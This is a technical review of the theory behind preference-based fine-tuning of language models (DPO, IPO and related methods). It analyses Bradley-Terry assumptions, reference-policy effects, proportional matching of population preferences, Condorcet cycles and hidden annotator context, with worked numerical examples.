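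The discrepancy disappears with an infinite panel if the population follows a Bradley-Terry model. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, note that a fit to the expected vote counts recovers the true strengths exactly. If no Bradley-Terry model describes the population, the fit differs from P* even with an infinite panel, and zero loss then means agreement only with the fit.

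A worse problem arises when the panel is unanimous. iREPO computes the strengths with the method in Newman (2022), *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, which repeatedly recalculates each strength from the votes and the other strengths. After one step, a competitor that loses every contest has a strength of zero, and one that wins every contest has an infinite strength. The target log(w_s/w_l) is then infinite, so the loss is infinite for every policy that gives both responses positive probability.

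In general, a finite fit exists only if every response can be linked to every other by a chain in which each response received at least one vote over the next. With two responses, each must get at least one vote, so a unanimous panel leaves no finite fit. A panel of nine is unanimous 13% of the time if 80% of the population prefers A to C, and 63% of the time if 95% do. Extra responses help by adding links. When nine annotators compare A, B and C in all three pairs, there is no finite fit in only about 0.7% of cases.

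*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2025) notes that DPO's implicit rewards also tend towards infinite magnitude. In iREPO, however, the infinite value is in the target before training starts.

To keep every strength finite, Newman proposes adding two fictitious contests for each competitor, one won and one lost, against an opponent of average strength. For two responses and a 9-0 vote, the target becomes 2.67, which corresponds to a winning probability of 94%. The fictitious contests also change targets that were already finite. For a 6-3 vote, the target falls from 0.69 to 0.62. A policy with zero loss on such targets would give the majority's choice a slightly lower preference probability than its share of the panel's vote, though the difference shrinks as the panel grows.

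Another weakness of iREPO's pseudocode is that it updates all the strengths at once from their previous values, while Newman's proof of convergence covers updates made one at a time. Han and colleagues show that simultaneous updates may fail to converge. For example, if two responses both start with strength 1 and the vote between them is 6-3, the first pass gives strengths of 2 and 1/2, and the second returns both to 1. The target therefore alternates between log 4 and 0 and never reaches the correct value, log 2. One-at-a-time updates reach log 2 in a single pass. Simultaneous updates do converge for A, B and C when the votes are in the population proportions, with the error shrinking by about 40% in each pass.

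### Theorem 4.5: finite panels and finite samples

Lemma 4.4 concerns an idealised policy. Theorem 4.5 concerns the policy that minimises the training loss in round t, computed from m examples with h annotators each. Its bound is

average total variation distance from P* ≤ O(1/√h) + O(√(C/m)),

where O(·) hides constants. The average runs over pairs that the ideal policy of Lemma 4.4 would write, so the theorem does not directly bound the error on what the trained policy writes.

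The proof applies the triangle inequality, with the vote share P^h as the intermediate point. The distance from P* to the implied probability is at most the distance from P* to P^h plus the distance from P^h to the implied probability, and each of these two distances gives one term of the bound.

The term 1/√h measures how far the vote share in a panel of h annotators differs from the population's. Under the usual definition of total variation, the expected gap on any one pair is at most 1/(2√h). This bound is 0.17 for nine annotators, and lowering it to 0.01 takes 2,500 annotators per pair. Le and colleagues state the bound for all pairs simultaneously, but the ordinary law of large numbers does not support that stronger claim when there are very many pairs. The theorem needs only a bound on the average over pairs, which follows from the bound on each pair.

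The term √(C/m) accounts for the error from training on a finite sample of m pairs. Le and colleagues repeat the slope bound and the Cauchy-Schwarz step, then apply a standard result that the squared error of a least-squares fit shrinks in proportion to 1/m. The factor C, a concentrability coefficient, is the largest ratio, over all parameter settings, of the squared error on the ideal policy's pairs to the squared error on the training pairs. When C is 1, the error on the ideal policy's pairs is no larger than the error on the training pairs. The same guarantee takes 100 times as many samples when C is 100.

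The theorem drops the panel and support assumptions but keeps the zero-loss assumption, which the least-squares result requires. The paper's abstract is therefore only partly right to describe this as a practical result without the ideal assumptions. Without the zero-loss assumption, the training error would approach the lowest loss in the class instead of zero. The bound would need a third term, proportional to the square root of C times that lowest loss, which does not shrink as either m or h grows.

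The zero-loss assumption can also conflict with the use of a small panel. Suppose one fixed panel of nine votes on every pair, and the targets are the log-odds of its vote shares. Apart from unanimous votes, the possible odds are 8, 7/2, 2, 5/4 and their inverses. For a policy to match the votes on A, B and C, the odds for A over B times the odds for B over C must equal the odds for A over C. No combination of odds from that list satisfies this equation, so no policy can exactly reproduce a panel of nine's vote shares on three responses, however flexible the policy class is. A policy can match a panel of 15, but only for certain combinations of votes, such as 10-5 for A over B, 10-5 for B over C and 12-3 for A over C.

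Using fitted strengths as targets removes the contradiction within one set of responses. Targets from different sets can still contradict each other, because the fitted target for A against C depends on which other responses the panel compared them with. The targets also vary from panel to panel if a new panel votes each time a pair occurs. The theorem's two terms represent the panel's noise as error added to a perfectly learnable target, but the noise alone often makes the target unlearnable.

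Unanimous votes are also a problem here, because standard least-squares results require bounded targets and the log-odds of a 9-0 vote are infinite. The hidden constants are finite only if a method such as Newman's fictitious contests keeps the targets bounded.

### Experiments on Phi-2 and Mistral-7B

Le and colleagues tested iREPO in 2024 on two small open models, Phi-2 and Mistral-7B. The first round used existing pairs of responses, and the next two used responses generated by the models being trained. On five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, Mistral-7B averaged 70.2 after the last round, compared with 67.8 for DPO and 67.2 for IPO. Phi-2 averaged 65.4, compared with 64.4 for DPO and 64.1 for IPO. Mistral-7B had about half of its final lead over DPO after the first round, when it averaged 69.0, so the loss and its graded targets probably account for part of the gain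 and the self-generated responses for the rest. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put DPO, IPO and several other methods into one framework to study such design choices separately.

These scores do not test the zero-loss assumption, because the benchmarks do not measure the model's implied preference probabilities. A model can improve on science questions without those probabilities coming any closer to P*. Le and colleagues also varied the panel between 5 and 21 rankers and found little change in performance, but this does not test the assumption either. The 1/√h term halves over that range, but it bounds a distance that the experiment did not measure.

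The small β used in the experiments gives some reason to doubt that the loss came near zero. Le and colleagues set β to 0.001, and the implicit reward is β times a log-probability ratio. To reach a target of log 4, the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities must therefore move 1,386 nats from its value under the reference policy. Responses had at most 512 tokens each, so the change averages 1.35 nats per token even if both are full length. In the three-response example with a uniform reference, the policy with zero loss at this β would favour A over B by 2^1000 to 1, although a third of the population prefers B.

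## What a policy at the minimum of the loss does

In the last example, a policy with zero loss wrote A practically every time, although a third of the population prefers B. "The model matches human preferences" can mean three things, and only the first two are true of that policy:

- an implied match: the policy's implied preference probabilities equal P*;
- KL-optimality: the policy maximises the KL-regularised objective for the true reward r*;
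- a proportional match: the policy writes each response as often as the population favours it.

A perfect fit, meaning zero excess DPO loss or zero loss in regression to the exact log-odds, gives an implied match on every pair in the data. (The IPO minimum lacks even this. On a pair with P* = 2/3 it implies a probability of 0.54.)

KL-optimality also requires Bradley-Terry preferences, a policy that can produce every response the reference can, and comparisons that connect all the responses. Even then, the policy is optimal only for the β and the reference policy used in the loss. For example, with a uniform reference, the perfect fit at β = 1/2 is (16/21, 4/21, 1/21). That policy scores 0.76 on the objective with β = 1, where the best possible score is 0.85.

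Of the three, a user could observe only a proportional match by reading the model's responses. Implied probabilities depend on the reference and β, which the user doesn't see. With two responses, a proportional match means that a response preferred by two thirds of people appears two thirds of the time. With more responses the idea is less clear, but one natural version makes each response's probability proportional to its strength exp(r*), so that any two responses appear in the same ratio as people's preferences between them.

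### How β and the reference change the answer

All four policies below have zero excess loss on the A/B/C example with a uniform reference.

| β | Probability of A, B, C | Implied probability that A beats B | Share of A among responses that are A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45, 0.32, 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1/2 | 0.76, 0.19, 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 1/10 | 0.999, 0.001, 0.000001 | 0.67 | 0.999 |

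Only β = 1 gives a proportional match, and only because the reference is uniform. The perfect fit is proportional to π_ref exp(r*/β), so it is proportional to exp(r*) exactly when

π_ref ∝ exp((1 − 1/β) r*).

At β = 1 the right-hand side is constant, so the reference must be uniform. At β = 1/2 the reference must be (1/7, 2/7, 4/7), which reverses the population's preferences. At β = 2 it must be (0.45, 0.32, 0.23), and as β grows it must approach the target. A real reference policy is a language model that gives most strings almost no probability, and nobody chooses it to satisfy this equation.

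A policy at the minimum of the loss can still favour the response that most people like less, if the reference policy favours it strongly enough. Suppose a prompt has two responses, the reference policy produces the first 10% of the time, and two thirds of the population prefer the first. At β = 1, a perfect fit doubles the odds of the first response from 1:9 to 2:9, so the trained policy still produces it only about 18% of the time.

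| How often the policy writes the first response | Implied preference probability | Population DPO loss | KL-regularised objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the reference) | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.069 |
| 18% (the perfect fit) | 0.67 | 0.637 | 0.095 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.838 | −0.164 |
| 67% (a proportional match) | 0.95 | 1.018 | −0.472 |

The policy that writes the first response in proportion to its support has a much higher DPO loss than an untrained model. Lowering β raises how often the perfect fit writes the first response, from 31% of the time at β = 1/2 to 67% at β = 0.24 and 99% at β = 0.1. The rate at β = 0.24 matches the response's support, but only for this reference. If the reference had been evenly split, the perfect fit at β = 0.24 would write the first response 95% of the time.

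*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) measures this effect. For each pair in a preference dataset, the reference model's probabilities, β and the proportion of raters preferring each response determine whether the ideal optimum of DPO or RLHF makes the preferred response more probable. The fraction of pairs for which it does is the "idealized ranking accuracy". This was below 100% for existing algorithms, largely because reference models rarely rank the responses correctly. The ranking accuracy of trained models was far lower still.

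### The claim that DPO needs a good reference

Yang and colleagues (ICML 2026) draw a stronger conclusion from the same effect, arguing that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only when the RLHF optimum ranks preferred responses first.

Write δ for the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and Δr* for the difference in true reward. The RLHF optimum has

δ* = δ_ref + Δr*/β,

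which is positive only if δ_ref > −Δr*/β. Yang and colleagues state this as a condition on the reference policy, to hold for every pair in the data. Where it fails, they say, DPO maximises an advantage over the reference while RLHF pursues a different objective. In the two-response example δ_ref is −2.20 and the threshold is −0.69, so the condition fails.

The derivation of DPO relies on an identity that holds whether δ* is positive or negative, so it doesn't use the condition. Yang and colleagues grant this in an appendix, but say the two objectives are equivalent only if the condition holds. Yet in the table above, the same policy has both the lowest DPO loss and the highest KL-regularised objective on a pair that violates the condition.

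The error is in the proof that the condition is necessary. Yang and colleagues start from the RLHF optimum, make the preferred response a little more likely, and calculate that the DPO loss falls. Their calculation counts only the annotators who chose the preferred response. In the example, raising that response's probability from 18% to 50% lowers the loss on those annotators' labels from 0.405 to 0.105, but raises the loss on the other third's labels from 1.099 to 2.303, so the average loss rises by 0.20.

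The same one-sided calculation would also appear to refute equivalence on pairs that satisfy the condition, because the loss on a winning label always falls as the winner becomes more likely. The other half of the proof, which shows that the condition is sufficient, relies on a finite optimum, which exists only if the loss includes both kinds of label. When every pair has a single label, DPO does differ from RLHF, regardless of which response the reference policy makes more likely.

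Yang and colleagues also define an "undesirable solution space" of policies that still favour the rejected response, though less than the reference does. In the example, these policies write the first response between 10% and 50% of the time. The RLHF optimum, at 18%, is one of them. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF can produce such a policy, and regard this as a correct trade-off that engineers can diagnose and change by adjusting β or improving the reward model. DPO makes the same trade-off at the population minimum, and adjusting β changes it in the same way.

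Their argument about gradients is stronger because it concerns what happens during training. DPO weights the update from each label by σ(−β(δ_θ − δ_ref)), where δ_θ belongs to the policy being trained. Yang and colleagues say this weight is already small when δ_ref is very negative, but at the start of training it is 1/2 for any reference. It then shrinks as the policy moves away from the reference. If δ_ref is −47 and β is 0.1, the weight has fallen to 0.009 by the time the two responses are equally likely. An ordinary training run may well end before that point, with the policy still favouring the rejected response. The weight never reaches zero, so the policy can still leave this region, but slowly. If the labels reflect a divided population, updates from labels favouring the other response eventually balance these updates, and the policy should stop at the optimum.

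How often this matters depends on how many pairs start far on the wrong side. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of preference pairs violate their condition. δ_ref varied widely, with a standard deviation of 46.7, while the correction Δr*/β averaged only 0.20. That corresponds to an average reward difference of 0.02, at which a Bradley-Terry population would split 50.5 to 49.5, so the reward scores were probably not on the log-odds scale that the theory requires. But even if every reward difference were log 2, the violation rate would still be about 40%, assuming δ_ref is roughly normally distributed.

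Much of the spread probably comes from length. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so at one nat per token, 47 extra tokens lower it by 47 nats. A reference policy can therefore assign a preferred response a lower probability merely because it is longer, so a pair that violates the condition does not necessarily show that the reference policy is poor at distinguishing better responses from worse ones.

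Yang and colleagues' remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), subtracts a margin inside the DPO loss:

γ(1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)).

With γ = 0.195, the population minimum in the two-response example moves from 18% to 50%. The policy at that minimum no longer has an implied match, since its implied probability is 0.90, and it no longer maximises the original RLHF objective. CPO therefore changes the target, which may be desirable in itself if correct ranking matters more than staying near the reference.

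To test CPO, Yang and colleagues made the reference worse by training it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They then trained policies on the remaining pairs with DPO and CPO and scored them on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers. The length-adjusted win rates were 17%, 15% and 16% for DPO, and 28%, 27% and 24% for CPO. During training, more pairs stayed in the undesirable region under DPO than under CPO. These results support the claim about weak gradients. They don't test what happens at the population minimum, because no finite training run on single labels reaches it.

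### Training for a proportional match

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, take the proportional match as the goal. They give the example of a restaurant chain that asks a model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish, and needs to know whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. They call a policy preference-matching if π(y|x) is proportional to exp(r(x, y)), and ask which penalty would make such a policy optimal.

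Let the objective be the average of r + R(π), where R is an unknown function of the response's own probability. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one, gives

r + R(π) + πR′(π) + λ = 0

for each response. At the target policy r equals log π plus a constant. The middle two terms are the derivative of πR(π), so that derivative must equal −log π plus a constant. Integrating and dividing by π gives

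R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The constants do not affect the optimum. The remaining terms are the average reward plus the policy's entropy, with a weight of exactly one on the entropy.

The RLHF objective at β = 1 is the same except for one extra term, the average of log π_ref, which rewards responses that the reference already favours. Xiao and colleagues call this effect an algorithmic bias because it persists even when the reward model is perfect. Removing the term moves the optimum in the two-response example from 18% to 67%. Replacing the KL divergence with another divergence from the same broad family doesn't remove the bias. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference gives one of two responses almost no probability, and the trained policy does the same. For pairs of responses sampled from Llama-2-7B, the reference's relative probabilities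 were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They too suspect that differences in length are the cause.

The reference term is also useful because it suppresses nonsense, as their first experiment showed. After training with the entropy penalty alone, the small model OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF, and its output no longer read like natural language. (Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step.) OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10^47 possible ten-token texts, nearly all of them nonsense. Without the reference policy to suppress these texts, the reward model would have to score each about 108 lower than a good response to keep their combined probability from exceeding that of the one response.

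Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy penalty only to responses whose probability under the reference model is at least α, and keep the KL penalty for the rest. They prove that the optimum is still preference-matching among the responses that meet the threshold. With α = 0.3 and β = 1, this method reduced the average divergence between Llama-2-7B's relative probabilities and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. Perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6, and the average response grew from 108 tokens to 254. Hardly any response of that length has a probability of 0.3 under a language model, so the threshold presumably applied to single tokens, while the theorem is about whole responses. The preferences also came from a reward model, so the experiment doesn't establish how closely the policy matched people's preferences.

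A proportional match is not always desirable. If 80% of annotators recognise the right answer to a maths problem, a proportional policy gives a wrong answer one time in five. Xiao and colleagues want a proportional match only for prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste.

### When the reference is already right

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a broad family of losses including DPO and IPO, a minimiser that improves on the reference policy for prompts where the reference is poor must move away from the ideal policy on prompts where the reference was already ideal. For DPO, this happens because a policy equal to its reference implies a probability of 1/2 for every pair, so if the data contain any real preference, changing the policy can lower the loss.

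Two prompts each have responses A, B and C and the usual preferences. On the first, the reference policy is already the proportional policy (0.57, 0.29, 0.14). On the second, the reference policy has the reverse, (0.14, 0.29, 0.57). The perfect DPO fit for each prompt is as follows.

| β | Reference already proportional | Reference reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59, 0.28, 0.13 | 0.16, 0.29, 0.55 |
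| 1 | 0.76, 0.19, 0.05 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.88, 0.11, 0.01 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 |

At β = 1/2, DPO corrects the policy exactly on the second prompt but badly distorts it on the first. At β = 10, DPO leaves the policy nearly unchanged on the first prompt but hardly improves it on the second.

Hu and colleagues present the result as holding for any definition of the ideal policy, but how much it matters in practice depends on whether one wants a proportional match or some other fixed target. The KL-regularised optimum is defined relative to the reference policy and equals the reference only when every response has the same reward. Someone who wants that optimum should expect training to sharpen a reference that already agrees with the population.

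EXPO, the proposed alternative, has two versions. The first sums a logistic loss on the policy's own log-probabilities, equivalent to DPO with β = 1 and a uniform reference, and a KL penalty for departing from the actual reference. If the reference already favours responses in proportion to the population's preferences, it minimises both terms, so training does not change it. The second version regresses π(y_w)/(π(y_w) + π(y_l)) towards a weighted average of the population's preference and the reference's. With equal weights, the target in the two-response example is 38%, halfway between 10% and 67%.

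Hu and colleagues tested the first version of EXPO on three responses with ideal probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With almost no weight on the reference, DPO and IPO put nearly all their probability on the first response, while EXPO came close to the ideal. They also report that EXPO had higher win rates than DPO on real dialogue data, with GPT-4 as the judge, although win rates don't measure proportionality. As the weight on the reference approaches zero, EXPO's target approaches the policy that made OPT-1.3B incoherent, so the weight would presumably need to stay well above zero for a language model.

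### First choices cannot be recovered from pairs

"As often as the population favours it" could also mean that a response appears as often as people rank it first. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adopts this reading, calls it population-proportional alignment, and shows that no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can achieve it exactly.

The proof uses two populations. In one, a third of people rank the responses A-B-C, a third B-A-C and a third C-A-B. In the other, two thirds rank them A-B-C and one third C-B-A. In both, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer A to C, and two thirds prefer B to C. But the shares of first choices are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) in the first population and (2/3, 0, 1/3) in the second. An algorithm that receives identical comparisons must return the same policy, so that policy fails to match the first-choice shares of at least one population.

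No reward function reproduces these preferences, but the same problem can occur when one does. The running example, which follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, could come from a population in which, of every 15 people, 8 rank A-B-C, 2 rank A-C-B, 2 rank B-A-C and 3 rank C-B-A. The shares of people who rank A, B and C first are then 0.67, 0.13 and 0.20. More people rank C first than rank B first, even though two thirds prefer B to C. A policy that fits the comparisons perfectly, with β = 1 and a uniform reference, gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, and the discrepancy can't be detected from the comparisons.

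The share of people who rank a response first can't exceed the share who prefer it to any given rival, so the comparisons cap the first-choice shares of A, B and C at 2/3, 1/3 and 1/5. Kim and colleagues propose making each response's probability proportional to its cap, which gives (0.56, 0.28, 0.17) here. The caps sum to 1.2, so each response's probability is at least 1/1.2, or 83%, of its first-choice share, whichever population produced the data. With two responses, the probabilities equal the first-choice shares. But no algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 2/M of each share for every population, where M is the number of responses, so with 20 responses the guarantee is at most a tenth.

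Kim and colleagues also prove that any such guarantee rules out always choosing a response that beats every other by majority vote, because the losing responses would then get no probability. In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF won 78% of comparisons against a film picked at random, but gave no probability to some people's favourites. Their proposed rule won 60%, and every film got at least 49% of its first-choice share on average. Their version of RLHF has no KL penalty, so a response preferred by even 51% of people gets all the probability. With a penalty and a reference policy that gives two responses equal probability, the response preferred by 51% gets a probability of 51% at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01.

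The rule was harder to apply to a language model. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on simulated preferences among ten colours. With the rule, the colour that fared worst got only 9% of its first-choice share, compared with almost none under DPO. The win rate against the original model was 62%, compared with 86% for DPO.

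## Whether one reward function can reproduce a population's choices

Kim and colleagues consider populations in which people have different rankings. The Bradley-Terry model uses a single reward function for a whole population, and such a function exists only if the population's preferences satisfy a strict numerical condition.

### Log-odds must add up

Write ℓ(y, y′) for the log-odds of P*(y ≻ y′|x), and suppose no preference is unanimous. The Bradley-Terry model holds on a prompt exactly when

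ℓ(A, C) = ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C)

for every three responses A, B and C. The model implies this equation because, as in the running example, differences in reward add up along a chain. Conversely, if the equation always holds, one can pick any response as a baseline and use each response's log-odds against it as its reward.

Ten responses form 45 pairs but have only nine independent reward differences, so nine of the preference probabilities determine the other 36. If the population's probabilities don't satisfy this constraint, no policy of any size has zero excess DPO loss on all the pairs, because a policy gives each response only one implicit reward.

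A single reward function can fail to reproduce a population's choices only where comparisons form a loop. If annotators compare A with B and B with C but never A with C, some reward function fits the two choice probabilities, whatever they are. The same is true when each prompt has only one pair of responses, as in many preference datasets. A flexible enough policy class is then well-specified for any population, and the Bradley-Terry model acts as a prediction about unlabelled pairs.

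A population can violate the condition even if each of its members satisfies it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves this for mixtures of Bradley-Terry models. Suppose A, B and C have strengths in the ratio 9:3:1 for two thirds of annotators and 1:3:9 for the rest. The larger group prefers A to B with probability 3/4 and the smaller group with probability 1/4, so the population probability is 7/12, and it is the same for B over C. For A over C, the group probabilities are 9/10 and 1/10, and their weighted average is 0.633. Under a single Bradley-Terry model, however, the odds for A over C would be the product of the other two odds, each 7 to 5. That gives 49 to 25, or a probability of 0.662.

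Now suppose the population has three equal groups that rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a reward function would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. The table compares both populations' choices with the best fit any policy can achieve when the three pairs are equally frequent.

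| Pair | Two groups: P* | Best fit | Three groups: P* | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.583 | 0.573 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| B over C | 0.583 | 0.573 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| A over C | 0.633 | 0.643 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Excess loss (nats) | | 0.0002 | | 0.057 |

No single reward function exactly reproduces the two-group population's choices, but a standard 5% test would need about 9,000 labels on this one prompt to have an even chance of detecting the misfit. For the cycle, about 34 labels are enough. The best fit to the cycle is the policy DPO starts from, so DPO learns nothing from this population, even though it has a clear majority on every pair.

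### How common cycles are

A reward function might be useful even if it gets the probabilities wrong. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) ask only that it give the higher reward to whichever response the majority prefers. They prove that, if there are no ties, such a function exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle (a Condorcet cycle). Any longer cycle contains a cycle of three responses, so it is enough to check triples. The two-group population has no cycle, so such a function exists for it.

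Liu and colleagues simulated the ways a population can divide among the six possible rankings of three responses, and found that about 6% of these divisions produce a cycle. They also proved that cycles become nearly certain with many responses. If m ≥ 3 annotators each rank n responses at random, the probability of a majority cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for positive constants c₁ and c₂. The theorem covers uniformly random rankings and rankings drawn from a Luce model, in which an annotator repeatedly picks the next response with probability proportional to a fixed weight that lies within set bounds.

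Liu and colleagues conclude from this that reward models almost never capture human preferences accurately. But under the Luce model, pairwise preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with the Luce weights as strengths, so a reward function can reproduce the population's preferences exactly. The cycles come from sampling few annotators. With weights of 4:2:1, the majority votes of three annotators form a cycle 2.5% of the time, and this probability approaches zero as the panel grows. The theorem is therefore a reason for caution about training on the majority votes of small panels, but it doesn't show whether whole populations have cyclic preferences.

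Most recent measurements are of language models acting as judges, which now supply many preference labels. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two models compare three other models' answers to the same instructions. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a rate for GPT-4o's labels on a preference dataset.

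| Judge | Intransitive triples | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.0% | *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0% to 8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| Llama-4 | 12.2% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9% to 22.9% | Xu and colleagues |

A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles most often when the three competing models were similar in quality. Part of the intransitivity came from position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. When Xu and colleagues averaged the judgements over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar studies and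 concludes that intransitivity is common but worse in weaker judges. Much of the intransitivity therefore looks like noise on close comparisons.

The Bradley-Terry condition requires log-odds to add across pairs, which is stricter than the absence of cycles. Xu and colleagues also tested this more directly. For each pair in a triple, they predicted the judge's preference probability by adding the log-odds along the other two pairs, then calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities. The divergence averaged 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Using natural logarithms, the three-group cycle above would score 0.12 and the two-group mixture less than 0.001. GPT-4-Turbo therefore departs considerably from additive log-odds even though it seldom produces a cycle.

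None of these rates describes people. Papers that reject the Bradley-Terry model because of evidence about how people choose tend to cite much older work, such as May (1954) and Tversky (1969), on individuals whose choices are intransitive. A population can have cyclic preferences even if every member's choices are transitive, as the three-group example shows.

### What the best fit represents

When no reward function reproduces the preferences, DPO still has a minimiser, and its meaning follows from a short calculation. Suppose the two responses in each pair are independent draws from a distribution μ. Setting the derivative of the population DPO loss to zero gives, for every response y,

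Σ μ(y′) σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) = Σ μ(y′) P*(y ≻ y′),

where r̂ is the fitted implicit reward and both sums run over all responses y′, with a response counted as beating itself half the time. The right side is the response's Borda count, its probability of beating a random response from μ. The fit therefore gets each response's average win rate right, even when it gets the individual pairs wrong. In the two-group example, A wins 60.8% of its comparisons with B and C on average, both in the population and under the fit.

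The left side of the equation is the same increasing function of r̂(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher fitted reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for reward models trained on uniformly sampled pairs, and Shirali and colleagues extend it to DPO. The DPO result concerns the ranking of responses by implicit reward, which may differ from their ranking by how often the policy writes them.

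IPO pursues the same average directly. Let w(y) be the probability that y beats a random response from μ. Azar and colleagues show that the optimal policy for their objective is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(w(y)/β).

This formula holds for any P*, including one with cycles, because w assigns a single number to each response, so the difference in w between responses a and c always equals the difference between a and b plus the difference between b and c. Azar and colleagues define an idealised squared loss whose targets are the true differences in w. They prove that only the optimal policy minimises this loss, and that the minimum is zero. They also show that the practical loss, which uses binary labels, differs from the idealised one only by a constant.

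IPO's optimal policy therefore doesn't have to bring the practical loss to zero, or even to its noise floor. In the three-group cycle, every response has w = 1/2, so the optimal policy is the reference policy. Its binary-label loss is 0.250, above the noise floor of 0.222. Instead of the Bradley-Terry assumption, the theorem requires that the policy class contain the optimum, that μ have the same support as the reference policy, and that the two responses in each pair be independent draws from μ.

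The results of both methods depend on which responses annotators see, even with unlimited labels. Under an exact Bradley-Terry model, the Borda order matches the reward order for any μ, but in a mixed population the Borda order can change with μ. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user, whose rewards for three responses are (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4). When the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two are equally frequent, DPO gives the second response the highest implicit reward. When the third response's share rises to 4%, the first response has the highest implicit reward instead.

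To see how often this might matter, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 of the questions, some change in the sampling distribution altered the Borda ranking, and for 136 it altered the top answer. In half of those 306 cases, a total variation distance of less than 0.23 from uniform sampling was enough to change the ranking. The rewards came from survey answers, so the results suggest how divided populations behave but don't measure the effect in a preference dataset for language models.

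### Average reward and hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information matters a great deal to poorer users.

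Suppose 80% of users have a reward that is 1 higher for an answer that omits the grant, and 20% have a reward that is 5 higher for an answer that mentions it. The average reward is 0.2 higher for the answer that mentions it. But the first group chooses the answer that omits it 73% of the time and the second group less than 1% of the time, so that answer wins 59% of comparisons. DPO fits this probability exactly and gives the answer that omits the grant an implicit reward 0.35 higher. The logistic function is nearly flat at large differences, so raising the second group's reward difference from 5 to 10 would hardly change the labels.

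More labels of the same kind can't fix this. A population in which everyone's reward is 0.35 higher for the answer without the grant would produce exactly the same statistics, although the two populations' average rewards rank the answers in opposite orders. Shirali and colleagues prove in general that the ranking by average reward cannot be learned from anonymous comparisons.

The problem can arise even when the population's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Shirali and colleagues consider three equally common types of user, with these rewards for summaries of different lengths:

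| Type of user | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but it wins 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others, and the short and long summaries split their comparisons evenly. A single reward function that scores the medium summary 0.013 above the other two reproduces all three probabilities, so DPO is well-specified here. A policy with zero excess loss matches P* on every pair, but it ranks the responses in the opposite order to the average reward.

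Whether average reward is the right goal is a separate question. Shirali and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages of the types' rewards give an ordering that stays the same whichever equivalent reward functions one starts from. Equal weights per person are then the natural choice. But a Bradley-Terry reward measures how consistently someone chooses one response over another, and someone who chooses more consistently doesn't necessarily care more about the outcome.

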